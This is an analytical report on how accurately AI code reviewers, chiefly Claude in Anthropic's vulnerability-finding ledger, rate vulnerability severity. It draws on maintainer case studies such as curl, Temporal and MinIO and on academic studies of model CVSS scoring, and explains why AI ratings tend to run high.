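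Claude's report assumed that last condition was met. The code shows what the internal service does when it is running, but each operator decides whether to run it. The report also didn't mention the workflow IDs, which may be easy or hard to guess depending on how each customer's application names its workflows. Help Net Security gives a slightly different account, in which the attacker's namespace already holds a privileged credential. In Temporal's description, the credential belongs to the server's own worker process, and the attacker tricks that process into using it.

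Anthropic hasn't published a CVSS vector for Claude's rating, but the version 3.1 formula shows how a reviewer could reach "critical" from these facts. Each row below assumes that someone with an ordinary account attacks over the network, leaks no information, and causes damage that crosses a security boundary.

| Attack Complexity | Harm to integrity and availability | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
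| Low | High | 9.6 | Critical |
| High | High | 8.2 | High |
| High | Low | 4.9 | Medium |

A reviewer who overlooks the configuration and the IDs would choose the first row. Accounting for them lowers the rating below critical, even if the damage is as bad as Claude thought. The last row uses Temporal's own view of the damage and is still rated medium, so part of the gap between critical and low may come from the change of CVSS version.

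Temporal has a stake in a low score, and people could reasonably argue that deleting another customer's workflows deserves a rating above Low. But CISA gives Temporal some support, because it marked the technical impact as partial in the full record, available in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

### MinIO: a password that only the cluster holds

MinIO is a storage system that can spread files across several servers. One command on the internal interface between these servers lets a server read several files at once. According to GCVE's *GHSA-XH8F-G2QW-GCM7* (2026), this command didn't reject storage locations containing "../", which means "move up one folder", so a caller could read files elsewhere on the machine. MinIO had a general filter for such paths, but it checked web addresses and form fields, not the part of the message that contained the location.

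Claude rated the flaw critical, the outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium, according to a copy of Anthropic's entry indexed by Vulners, a vulnerability search service. MinIO's score is 6.9 under version 4.0, mainly because an attacker needs a token signed with the cluster's root password. The servers share that password, so the attacker would first have to steal it or take over a server. The flaw also affects only clusters with more than one server, because a single server never opens the internal interface.

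A reviewer can tell from the code that the command requires a token, but not who holds the root password at a particular company or how well they guard it. The reviewer also has to recognise that someone with this password already controls everything stored in the cluster, so the only extra access the flaw gives them is to files outside it.

MinIO's advisory lists encryption keys and other customers' data among those files, and in some container setups the attacker could read any file on the host machine. The firm's "high" rating is therefore easy to defend, but Claude's "critical" is much harder. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that only lets an attacker read data scores at most 8.6, even if the attacker needs no password. To reach "critical", Claude must either have assumed a further step, such as using stolen keys to take over another system, or not have followed CVSS.

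Outsiders can no longer check which it was. Anthropic withdrew the report from its ledger on August 19 and now withholds the original text (Anthropic, *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio*, 2026).

### Why the hired firms agreed more often

Claude matched the contractors on 89% of the 198 reports and the public ratings on 48% of the 27 CVEs. The 48% is imprecise because there were so few CVEs (95% interval about 31% to 66%), but even the top of that range is far below 89%.

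Some of the gap comes from who did the rating. The firms start from Claude's report and reproduce the flaw, which tests whether it exists but may reveal little about how customers run the software. Maintainers know which services are optional and who holds which password, but they also have reasons to prefer a lower rating. Claude's largest error among the 27 was on Temporal, but Anthropic's entry for that flaw had no firm rating, so the error couldn't have lowered Claude's agreement with the firms.

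The choice of findings probably matters at least as much. The next table shows, for four sets of findings, how often the other rater also chose high or critical when Claude rated a real flaw that way.

| Other rater | Flaws Claude rated high or critical | Upheld as high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Hired firms, with a few by Anthropic, May 2026 | 1,587 | 69% |
| Hired firms, ledger of November 2026 | 1,430 | 96% |
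| Maintainers and independent scorers, 27 CVEs | 23 | 70% |
| Maintainers, ledger in summer 2026 | Not given | At most 56% |

On this test, the public ratings of the 27 CVEs were no harsher than the firms' ratings in May. The November figure stands out because the ledger over-represents flaws that a firm had already judged serious. The gap between 48% and 89% therefore doesn't simply show that hired firms are lenient. However, the third row has only 23 flaws, so the match with May could be partly luck.

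The last row comes from Garrity, who looked at every ledger entry with both a Claude rating and a maintainer's rating. Nearly five months after the project began, Claude had rated 91.5% of these entries high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers therefore upheld at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings, which assumes that Claude also gave a serious rating to every flaw in the maintainers' 51.3%.

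That figure may still make Claude's severity ratings look more accurate than they are. Anthropic explains that a maintainer's rating is available only when the maintainer provides one, typically in a published advisory. Projects usually have no reason to publish an advisory for what they consider an ordinary bug, so the comparison would leave out many of the findings Claude most overrated.

### curl: when "low" is too high

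In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code and sent the project a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was a bug with no effect on security. The report also described about twenty bugs not labelled as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms among those.

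Stenberg's post doesn't include the model's severity ratings for the five, so the May scan mostly tests whether the flaws were real. A second scan, which Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, tests severity more directly. On November 5, curl received 45 findings from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and 44 low.

| curl's verdict | Findings |
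|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The five findings that curl accepted included the one rated medium, which the team lowered to low. If "none" counts as a band, Claude's rating matched curl's on four of the 45 findings (9%) and was one band off on the rest. The scanner's mistake was to treat dozens of real but harmless bugs as security problems. It did not exaggerate in the usual sense, since it rated nothing high or critical.

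Curl had also begun to require more before calling something a low-severity vulnerability, and it now rates far-fetched cases "none" more often. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as low a year earlier. The stricter standard can't explain the whole result, because only about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but that the scanner classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

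### Missing vectors and project rules

Anthropic's explanation for such ratings is that maintainers often apply their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have access to when it rates a flaw. In Anthropic's words, "what one maintainer rates as critical another may rate as low." The company says the outside firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take this context into account.

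Curl doesn't use CVSS. Its security team assigns one of four severity levels based on its knowledge of the code and how people use it. A model without access to the team's current view of what counts as "low" will get some of those ratings wrong, however well it reads the code.

Temporal and MinIO, by contrast, scored their flaws with ordinary CVSS metrics, and the ratings fell because the attacks needed particular privileges or configurations. Any careful analyst should factor in those requirements, whatever the project's own severity rules. The MinIO case also shows that the firms don't fully account for the maintainer's context, since the firm still rated the flaw one severity band higher than MinIO did.

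For most entries in the ledger, outsiders can't tell which explanation applies. Garrity, who writes for VulnCheck, complained in June that it was impossible to see why Claude's ratings were inflated without the CVSS metrics. The metrics were still missing when Garrity compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' later in the summer. Garrity suspected that the model was making a generic judgment, without detailed instructions from someone who knew how to rate severity, but couldn't check.

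The criticism is fair. In Temporal's case, a vector from each side would let a reader see whether Claude had overlooked the difficulty of the attack, exaggerated the damage, or both. Each error needs a different correction. Vectors would help less with a project such as curl, which doesn't produce them.

### Whether the firms saw Claude's rating first

Anthropic has not said whether the firms see Claude's severity rating before giving their own, so some of the agreement may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer.

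Anthropic's wording is slight evidence that the reviewers had seen the AI's severity ratings. In its May update, the company wrote that reviewers reproduce each issue and "re-assess its severity", which is a natural way to describe checking an existing rating. But the phrase could also reasonably describe an independent second rating.

The firms weren't just copying Claude's ratings, since reviewers had lowered 493 of its high and critical ratings by May. But those ratings could still have anchored their judgment. An analyst who would have chosen "medium" without seeing Claude's rating might choose "high" after reading "critical". If so, comparing Claude's ratings with the firms' would understate how much Claude overrates severity and overstate how often it is right.

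Maintainers can be anchored too, but there are signs that they resist it. Curl's team knew that the scanner had called all 45 findings vulnerabilities and still rejected 40 of them. Temporal published its score on April 1, more than five weeks before the date Anthropic gives for sending its report. But Temporal may already have heard Claude's view, since its CVE record credits an outside discoverer and Temporal reserved the identifier the day after Anthropic logged the finding.

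The timing of the ratings can also skew the comparison. Anthropic keeps the severity Claude assigned when it first analysed the flaw, but a firm can revise its rating later, and Anthropic then shows the new value beside the original. Claude's initial rating may therefore be compared with a firm's revised one. This would make Claude look worse, while anchoring would make it look better, and Anthropic hasn't published enough to show which effect is larger.

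### Other companies' tools

These comparisons all involve Anthropic's models, and the results may not carry over to other AI reviewers, several of which curl has used. In his May post, Stenberg says that AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of their findings became CVEs. Curl also uses GitHub's Copilot and Augment Code to review proposed changes, and Stenberg says the code would be worse without them.

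Stenberg's counts of fixes and CVEs are good evidence that the tools find things worth fixing, but they don't show whether the tools rate severity accurately, because he doesn't compare the tools' ratings with curl's. OpenAI's published counts of critical and high findings have the same limitation.

Anthropic's ratings have drawn more criticism partly because the company publishes them beside those of the firms and maintainers, so anyone can count the disagreements. A buyer comparing tools shouldn't credit a vendor with a clean record if the vendor has never published that comparison. The buyer can ask for the tool's original ratings on a set of past findings and the ratings the affected projects eventually gave them.

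## How models score vulnerabilities that already have a rating

Anthropic's comparisons cover only its own models' ratings of flaws it chose to report. Academic researchers have run more controlled tests, in which they hide a flaw's public score and ask several models to work it out. The results depend heavily on what the models are given to read. A CVE description is written by someone who already understands the flaw, while an AI code reviewer has to start from the code. In all of these tests, an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the public score.

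### From a short description

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six language models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs published since 2019. The median description had 271 characters. Each prompt included two worked examples and asked for the eight CVSS 3.1 metrics, but not for a score or a severity band. GPT-5 did best, matching the public record on 79.0% of its answers. Always picking the most common answer for each metric would have matched 57.4%.

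| Metric | Always the most common answer | GPT-5 | NVD and CNAs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Attack Complexity | 84% | 85% | 89% |
| Privileges Required | 50% | 72% | 82% |
| User Interaction | 63% | 89% | 90% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% | 74% |
| Integrity | 37% | 78% | 78% |
| Availability | 40% | 68% | 77% |

GPT-5's advantage over the simple baseline varied widely by metric. On Integrity, it avoided about two thirds of the baseline's errors. On Attack Complexity, it beat a script that always answers "Low" by less than one percentage point, and the other five models did worse than the script.

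The last column, from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, shows how often the NVD and the 20 largest CNAs gave the same answer. It covers a different set of flaws, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5 matched the public record on User Interaction, Confidentiality and Integrity about as often as the CNAs matched the NVD. GPT-5 compares less well when VulDB is excluded, because the remaining CNAs agree with the NVD on 83% of answers for each impact metric. GPT-5 was clearly behind on Privileges Required, which descriptions often leave out.

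The models may have scored some vulnerabilities correctly from memory. In a trial on 1,000 CVEs, adding the CVE identifier to the prompt raised accuracy a lot because the models could recall the published vector. Jafarikhah and colleagues therefore left identifiers out of the main test, but they acknowledge that models could still have recognised well-known descriptions.

### Why a second model is a weak check

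Having a second model check a rating works well only if the two models make different mistakes, and the models in this study mostly didn't. All six were wrong about Availability on 28.7% of the CVEs, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected if their mistakes had been independent. GPT-5 was wrong on 32%, so for roughly nine in ten of its mistakes, the other five models were all wrong too.

The exact overlap between the models' errors is uncertain because two of the paper's figures conflict. It reports that all six models were wrong about Attack Complexity on 17.9% of the CVEs, but GPT-5's accuracy figure implies that it was wrong on only 15.3%. Still, an attempt to combine the models also suggests that their errors overlap. The researchers trained further classifiers on the six sets of answers and on how far the models agreed, then kept the best classifier for each metric. Average accuracy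 rose from 78.55% to 79.54%. Scope improved by three points, and no other metric improved by much more than one.

Models can make the same error when a description omits a fact and they all fill the gap with the most typical answer. For example, if an attack requires a login but the description doesn't mention it, several models may score the vulnerability as if no login were needed. A second model can't get the missing fact from the same text.

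The reference rating can also be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of security benchmarks, gives the example of CVE-2025-3484. The benchmark's vector required local access and user interaction, which scores 7.8. Most of the models' answers described a network attack that needs no user interaction, which scores 9.8. The CNA that scored the flaw had published the same vector as those answers, so the benchmark had counted correct answers as errors.

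When two models disagree about severity, at least one is wrong and a person should review the rating. Their agreement is much weaker evidence, because both may have made the same guess. A checker with new information, such as the login configuration, would be more useful than another model given the same text.

### A small model before and after training

*Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* tests Phi-3.5-mini, a much smaller model, on the same kind of input. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Its original training data ends in October 2023 and the test used CVEs from 2024, so memorization is much less of a concern.

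The study first asked the untuned model to read 2,000 descriptions and write the eight metrics, a score and a severity label for each. On the consistency check described earlier, only 3.4% of the model's scores matched its own metrics, and only 37.0% of its labels matched its scores.

The model labeled 62.4% of the flaws critical, but its own metrics put only 3.4% of them in the critical band. The NVD rated 13.3% critical, so the model seems to exaggerate severity if judged by its labels and to understate it if judged by its vectors.

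The researchers then trained the model on about 40,000 CVEs from 2022 and 2023, which took two and a half hours. For comparison, they trained a simple statistical model that counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to distinctive ones, but does not represent the meaning of sentences. The table shows how often each method's severity band matched the NVD's on the same 2,000 flaws.

| Method | Correct band |
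|---|---|
| Untuned model, label as written | 20.8% |
| Untuned model, label calculated from its metrics | 43.5% |
| Every flaw labeled medium | 47.5% |
| Word counts | 65.3% |
| Tuned model | 69.6% |

Calculating the label from the metrics more than doubled the untuned model's accuracy, but it was still less accurate than labeling every flaw medium. The calculation also increased the average error in the numerical score from 1.58 to 2.08 points. Doing the arithmetic in software makes a rating consistent, but it can't correct a metric that the model got wrong.

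Training almost eliminated the inconsistency. The tuned model's scores matched its metrics 99.8% of the time, and its labels always matched its scores. But about 30% of the labels were still wrong, so consistency is weak evidence that a rating is accurate. An inconsistent rating must have at least one wrong part.

The tuned model beat the word-count baseline by only about four points on this sample, and by 2.8 points on all 36,325 test CVEs. Much of what it learned was probably which words usually go with which ratings. For example, the description of a flaw in RoboDK, a robot programming tool, mentions a "heap-based buffer overflow" that may crash the application. The NVD scored the flaw 3.3, but the tuned model rated all three impact metrics High and scored it 7.8. It seems to have relied on the name of the weakness rather than the stated consequence.

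Other errors involved only one metric. One description says a malicious user creates an account through "a remote administrative service". The NVD took this to mean that the attacker needs high privileges and scored the flaw 7.2. The tuned model rated it as needing no privileges and scored it 9.8. Privileges Required was the wrong metric in 38% of the cases where the model got exactly one wrong.

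Mistakes on individual metrics add up. On the full test set, the tuned model got 87.9% of individual metrics right, but it got the complete vector right for only 48.8% of flaws and the severity band right for 69.9%. So per-metric accuracy, such as GPT-5's 79.0%, is not the share of severity labels a model gets right.

The errors were also uneven across the severity bands. Only 48.7% of the flaws that the tuned model labelled critical had a critical rating in the NVD. Of the flaws rated low in the NVD, the model labelled just 11.4% as low. Fewer than 2% of the training examples were rated low.

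The word counter would also be a poor check on the tuned model. Both systems got the band wrong on the same 24.2% of the test CVEs, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. When the tuned model was wrong, the word counter was right only about one time in five. The two systems work in completely different ways, which suggests that many shared errors come from the descriptions or the reference scores rather than from something specific to language models.

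The tuned model's severity accuracy rose with description length, from 61.7% on the shortest quarter of descriptions to 74.4% on the third quarter, then levelled off. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong correlation between length and accuracy, but a correlation over all lengths can easily miss a gain that levels off.

### From raw bug reports

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, tested severity prediction on the reports people write before a flaw has a CVE number, which are messier than CVE descriptions. An existing predictor trained on NVD descriptions had an average error of 0.89 points on that kind of text and 1.31 points on early reports, an increase of 47%.

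The researchers then built a system for early reports. It filters out sentences unrelated to security, then uses a large language model for the four metrics that describe how an attacker gets in and a small trained classifier for Scope and the three impact metrics. Its average error on 851 reports was 0.72 points. The older predictor had never been trained on such reports, so much of its extra error probably came from unfamiliar writing. The reports seem to contain enough of the necessary information for a system designed to find it.

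### From code

Scoring from code is closest to an AI reviewer's job, and models did much worse at it. *CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models for the CVSS metrics of known flaws and calculated the severity band from their answers. It also tested a chain of model "experts", each of which read the previous expert's answer before giving its own.

| Model | Correct band, single answer | Correct band, chain of experts |
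|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 27.4% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 15.5% |

Picking one of the four bands at random would be right 25% of the time, so most of these models showed no useful skill. The chain of experts helped only Qwen. It changed 11.9% of Claude's metric answers without improving Claude's overall accuracy, which is further evidence against relying on a second opinion that adds no new facts.

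The percentages are less precise than they look. The dataset has 852 flaws with eight labeled metrics each (6,816 in total), but the results are consistent with a test set of only 84 flaws. If so, Claude's 33.3% has a 95% interval of about 24% to 44%.

Small models trained for the task did better. The best one that saw only the vulnerable function got 41.3% of the bands right. The researchers' own system, CoSA, reached 47.2%. In CoSA, GPT-4.1 starts at the vulnerable function, looks through the functions that call it and the functions it calls, and collects and summarises evidence for each metric. A small trained model then picks the answers.

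A flaw in libsixel, an image library, shows why the surrounding code matters. The vulnerable function decodes a GIF already in memory, so its code doesn't show whether the image came from a local disk or the internet. A function higher in the call chain has an option to skip certificate checks on secure connections, which suggests the library can download images itself. The NVD rates the attack vector as Network, but someone who saw only the decoder might well choose Local.

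Yet even with the extra context, CoSA got Attack Vector right less often overall (67.9% of the time) than the model that saw only the function (73.4%). Its gains came mainly from other metrics, such as User Interaction. Across three test runs, the overall improvement in severity ratings amounts to about 15 flaws out of 252, which is encouraging but doesn't settle how much repository context helps.

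*On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a company could use small models on its own machines to score vulnerabilities without sending private code to a cloud service. The researchers, from William & Mary, Microsoft and Cisco, gave models C and C++ snippets of 50 to 300 characters and asked for a CVSS score. They took the snippets from Big-Vul, a public dataset, because Cisco's own data was confidential.

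The study measures error as the average squared difference between the predicted and published scores. GPT-4o mini, the cloud model included for comparison, had the lowest error, 3.08, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.75 points. The best local model, CodeLlama 13B, had an error of 4.90, a typical miss of about 2.2 points.

GPT-4o mini was barely better than a script that gives every snippet the average score, and CodeLlama was clearly worse. The script's squared error would equal the variance of the published scores. In GPT-4o mini's best test, their standard deviation was 1.79, so the script's squared error would have been 1.79², or 3.20. The paper recommends the smaller CodeLlama 7B, which had a squared error of around 7, as a practical local option, but these figures don't support using it to rate severity.

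The task may have been impossible for many snippets because they contained no flaw to rate. Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026), in *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, count 11,823 vulnerable functions in Big-Vul and about 253,000 that aren't vulnerable. The Cisco study drew on a pool of more than 60,000 short snippets. If both papers describe the same data, at least four in five of those snippets had no flaw, even though each came with a severity score. This could explain why CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o mini so often predicted a severity of "none". I would put little weight on the Cisco study as evidence of how well models rate real flaws.

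Sultana and her co-authors used only the vulnerable functions in their severity test. They compared ten open models, most with about seven billion parameters, on equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-severity flaws. They paired each of five general models with a related coding model. Without examples, the pairs averaged F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.35, about the same as random guessing, which would score about 0.33. With three examples in the prompt, they averaged 0.36 to 0.48. After training, individual models scored between 0.63 and 0.84.

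The trained models' results look much better than CoSA's, but their test was easier. It had three severity bands instead of four, and the prompts included a written description and the weakness type as well as the code. One flaw can also affect several similar functions, so a trained model may be tested on near-copies of its training examples. Jiang and colleagues kept one function per flaw and split the data by CVE to prevent this, but Sultana and colleagues don't mention doing so.

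### Repeated runs and reworded input

None of these studies reports how often a model changes its severity label when it rates the same flaw again. Rodriguez-Cardenas et al. ran many of their prompts 30 times but published the average error, not the spread of scores for individual snippets. Tenable's test, described earlier, is still the most direct evidence on this question.

In tests of related tasks, models' findings varied between repeated runs. *SWR-Bench* (2025) had one model review the same proposed changes five times, and only 27 of the known defects turned up in all five reviews. In *The History Is the Detector*, 73.0% of findings supported by several judgments within one scan appeared in all ten scans, compared with 15.8% of findings that rested on a single judgment. Severity labels might show a similar pattern, but that would need testing.

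*Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tested five tools that revise code in response to review comments, using code rewritten in nine ways that left its behaviour unchanged. The tools' consistency fell by up to 45.3%, and changes near the code under discussion had the largest effect. The study didn't test severity ratings, but an AI reviewer's ratings could be just as sensitive to changes such as a renamed variable.

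Repeating a rating can't remove a consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that when language models graded essays, each model was fairly consistent across runs but tended to be too harsh or too lenient in its own way. Averaging more runs made the scores more precise without correcting that bias.

### Severity labels on proposed changes

Many AI reviewers work on pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team checks before accepting. Benchmarks for this work often require severity labels, but good figures on their accuracy are hard to find.

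The severity labels may be of little use for ranking security flaws. One prompt in *CR-Bench* (2026) defines "high" as crashes and security problems, "medium" as data corruption or incorrect behaviour, and "low" as minor issues. A reviewer that followed this literally would rate every security flaw high. A newer version, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), also has a model classify the severity of each known bug from its description and the correct fix. Unless people check those classifications, comparing them with a reviewer's labels would only show whether two models agree.

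*PROBE* (2026) gives its coding agents more careful severity definitions. The agents must assume that a bug is real when rating its severity, so that doubt about whether it exists doesn't affect the rating. If they are unsure between two bands, they must choose the lower one. A crash that needs a malicious input can be rated high but not critical. These rules are clear enough to test, but they differ from CVSS, so public scores would be the wrong reference.

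A benchmark can also test the decision a label leads to. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model review pull requests for security, then repeated the reviews to see whether the decision to block a change stayed the same. This consistency matters to teams that block changes automatically, but the test can't show whether a rating moved from critical to high, since both might block the change.

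### What stronger models might change

These scoring tests don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. The newest OpenAI model in the description tests was GPT-5, and the code tests used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and smaller models. The poor results from code therefore aren't a reliable estimate of what a current reviewer can do.

Better models probably rate severity better. GPT-5 matched the CVSS answers six percentage points more often than GPT-4o on the same descriptions. Current reviewers can also search a repository and run the code, while most of these tests gave the model a fixed piece of text. The untuned Phi model's failure to match its own score may be mainly a problem with small models, but that needs checking for each product.

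A more capable model still can't determine facts missing from its input. The Claude model that rated the Temporal flaw was much more capable than most of those tested here, but it still assumed a configuration that each operator chooses. Old CVEs also become less useful as a test with each new model, because their published scores are more likely to be in its training data. A fair test of a current reviewer would need flaws whose details and scores became public after its training ended.

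## Why AI ratings run high and what corrects them

Most comparisons of Claude's severity ratings with people's found more overstatement than understatement. The most detailed account of why language models overstate severity comes from *Narratives Mislead*, an October 2026 study of bug bounty reports. In a bug bounty, a company pays outside researchers for the flaws they report, usually more for severe ones.

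### Eight models on 240 bounty reports

The researchers chose 240 public reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on a full CVSS vector for each one. By those vectors, 43 flaws were critical, 77 high, 94 medium and 25 low, and one scored zero. Eight models scored each flaw from the full report. Some prompts added a worked example, instructions to reason step by step, or both, for 30 setups in all. The table gives each model's best result.

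| Method | Correct band |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.8% |
| Word counts, trained on other bounty reports | 42.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 42.1% |
| Every report labeled medium | 39.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 38.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% |

With 240 reports, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the best models' lead over simple word counts is barely larger than the noise. Changing the prompt changed GPT-4o's score by only five points. Training the small models on 4,041 other reports brought the best of them to 56.3%, but the researchers chose that training setup based on its result on the same 240 reports, so the figure is probably too high.

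All 30 setups scored at least 45.4% of the reports too high, and the worst did so for 91.0%. These figures count any excess, even a tenth of a point, so a report scored too high may still have been placed in the right severity band. The lean toward high scores wasn't universal, since one setup scored 47.9% of the reports too low and so at most 52.1% too high. The mix of reports can't explain the general pattern, because a rater who always answered "medium" would have overstated the severity of 26 reports and understated that of 120.

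The models did worst on low-severity reports. With a worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25, and none recognised the report that scored zero. Seven of the eight models rated too many reports high, as many as 123 when the correct number was 77. They didn't generally overuse "critical", which they gave to between 2 and 46 reports when the correct number was 43. Claude's record on open-source flaws looks different, because the outside firms lowered its critical labels far more often than its other labels.

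All eight models are well behind those of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a current reviewer would perform. The researchers argue that the problem will persist as models improve, because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did no better than GPT-4o. But a comparison among a few models of similar age is weak evidence for that. Their explanation of the errors will probably remain valid for longer than the percentages.

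### Three causes

To find out why, the researchers read the models' reasoning on three randomly chosen reports and the one that scored zero. They found three recurring mistakes.

Models treat possible damage as demonstrated damage. One report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files outside the intended folder, and said the attacker could, for instance, plant login keys or a script that accepts commands over the web. The agreed vector rates confidentiality impact as None, because overwriting a file discloses nothing. Every model that gave a usable rating chose High. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files leads to running code, which leads to reading data. That reasoning may break FIRST's rule about how far to follow consequences, but the vendor's rating is also debatable, because an attacker who can replace a login key can certainly log in.

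Models also mistake severe damage for a change in Scope. Scope depends on whether the harm crosses into a component under separate security control, regardless of its size. The researchers tested this with an example from the CVSS 3.0 specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all of the computer's system files. The correct answer is Unchanged, because Word and those files are under the same authority. All eight models answered Changed. A newer model answered correctly, but it may have remembered the example, which appears word for word in the specification.

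Scope mistakes can also lower a score. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, gave three general-purpose models reports of 72 stored cross-site scripting flaws. The correct Scope for these flaws is always Changed, because the script runs in the victim's browser. Without worked examples, the best result was 11 correct out of 72. In one case, the model reasoned that the same application controlled both the server and the page it displayed. So there is good evidence that models misunderstand Scope, but weaker evidence that this raises ratings overall.

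Finally, when a report leaves out details, models rate the flaw as if the worst case were true. Their output often noted that a report was incomplete and then gave a higher severity, which GPT-4o's output described as being conservative. The results by type of flaw fit this explanation. Typical accuracy was lowest, at 28.6%, for unrestricted file uploads. The harm from these flaws depends on what the server does with the file, which reporters often leave out.

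The researchers count this as a mistake because they take CVSS to treat missing facts as unknown. FIRST allows more room for worst-case scoring. An analyst scoring a code library without knowing which programs use it should assume the "reasonable worst-case" and explain the assumption. For an image converter, that means assuming a program will pass it untrusted pictures from the internet. FIRST also tells analysts to assume any reasonable configuration that the attack needs. Claude's assumption that Temporal's optional service was running is therefore defensible under CVSS 3.1 if operators normally run it. It would be a mistake to leave such an assumption unstated, or to keep it after someone has supplied the missing fact.

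The researchers derived all three causes from a handful of reports and didn't count how often each occurs across the 240. An AI code reviewer works from code, not from a report by someone hoping for a bigger payment. But it still works out how an attack would happen before rating the flaw, and it can make the same leaps in reasoning. Claude's critical rating for the MinIO flaw may be an example.

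### Why a low rating is harder to justify

A reviewer can support a high rating with one plausible route to serious harm, but a low rating implies that no worse route exists, and bug reports seldom contain evidence of that. The same problem arises when the reviewer reads the code. It can mark the attack vector as Network once it finds one internet-facing page that calls the vulnerable function, but to mark it as Local, it has to check that no caller exposes the function to the network.

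The CVSS formula adds to the difficulty. The next table shows how the score falls as the analyst establishes obstacles to the attack. It assumes Scope Unchanged and the smallest harm that scores above zero, which is one impact metric at Low and the other two at None.

| What the analyst has established | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles: anyone on the internet can attack | 5.3 | Medium |
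| The attacker needs an ordinary account | 4.3 | Medium |
| The attacker must already be working on the machine | 4.0 | Medium |
| Success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 3.7 | Low |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account and a victim's click | 3.5 | Low |
| The attacker needs an administrator's account | 2.7 | Low |

Even trivial harm is rated medium until someone shows that the attack is hard to carry out. A model that assumes an attack faces no obstacles unless the report mentions some will therefore almost never give a low rating, even if it judges the harm perfectly. This fits the bounty study, which found almost no low ratings.

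Newer models can rate findings as low severity. Claude gave that rating to nearly all the findings in curl, but curl's team judged that most of them had no security impact at all.

### Let the formula compute the score

The simplest correction is to have the model choose the metrics and let ordinary software calculate the score. This would have prevented two errors in the bounty study, where DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA 3.1 405B both gave 9.8 for a vector whose correct score is 10.0. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a figure recalled from the official calculator, and LLaMA used an invented numerical weight for Scope.

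Calculating the label wouldn't have reduced the upward bias, because both scores were too low and already in the critical band. For the small Phi model discussed earlier, it did end the exaggeration, but more than half of the labels were still wrong. The main benefit is that every remaining error is in a metric, where a person can find it.

### Separate claimed effects from observed ones

If a persuasive story about the damage inflates a score, one remedy is to rearrange the report so that the story doesn't count. The bounty researchers tried this on four reports. A model that hadn't seen the published scores sorted each report into fields, such as:

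- the vulnerable component and whose authority it runs under
- who controls the input, and what the attack requires
- the capability that the attacker gains
- the effect that the reporter's demonstration produced
- the consequences that the reporter claims, quoted but not scored
- the facts that are missing for each metric

Two current models then scored the original and rearranged versions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had no tools.

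One report described an application that doesn't ask for the password when someone changes an account's email address. Given the original text, Opus inferred that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. It rated confidentiality and integrity High, for a score of 6.1. Given the rearranged version, Opus still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both metrics Low, for a score of 4.2.

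The new format did more than correct the exaggerated impact. Under the CVSS formula, changing only those two metrics would have lowered the score to 3.4 or 3.5, so Opus must also have changed at least one other answer in a way that raised it. The score also depended on the wording. Opus gave 2.4 to an earlier rearranged version that included an explicit statement that the reporter had not claimed a takeover.

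Whether 4.2 is an improvement depends on which reference score is used. The NVD gave the flaw 3.5, but the score agreed on Huntr was 8.1, which includes the takeover's impact. On a code injection report, rearranging the text lowered Opus's score from 9.8 to 7.8 because one field recorded that the attacker's input came from the same machine. That moved the score further from both Huntr's 9.4 and the NVD's 9.8. The format lowers scores, but four reports with disputed reference ratings can't show that it makes the scores more accurate.

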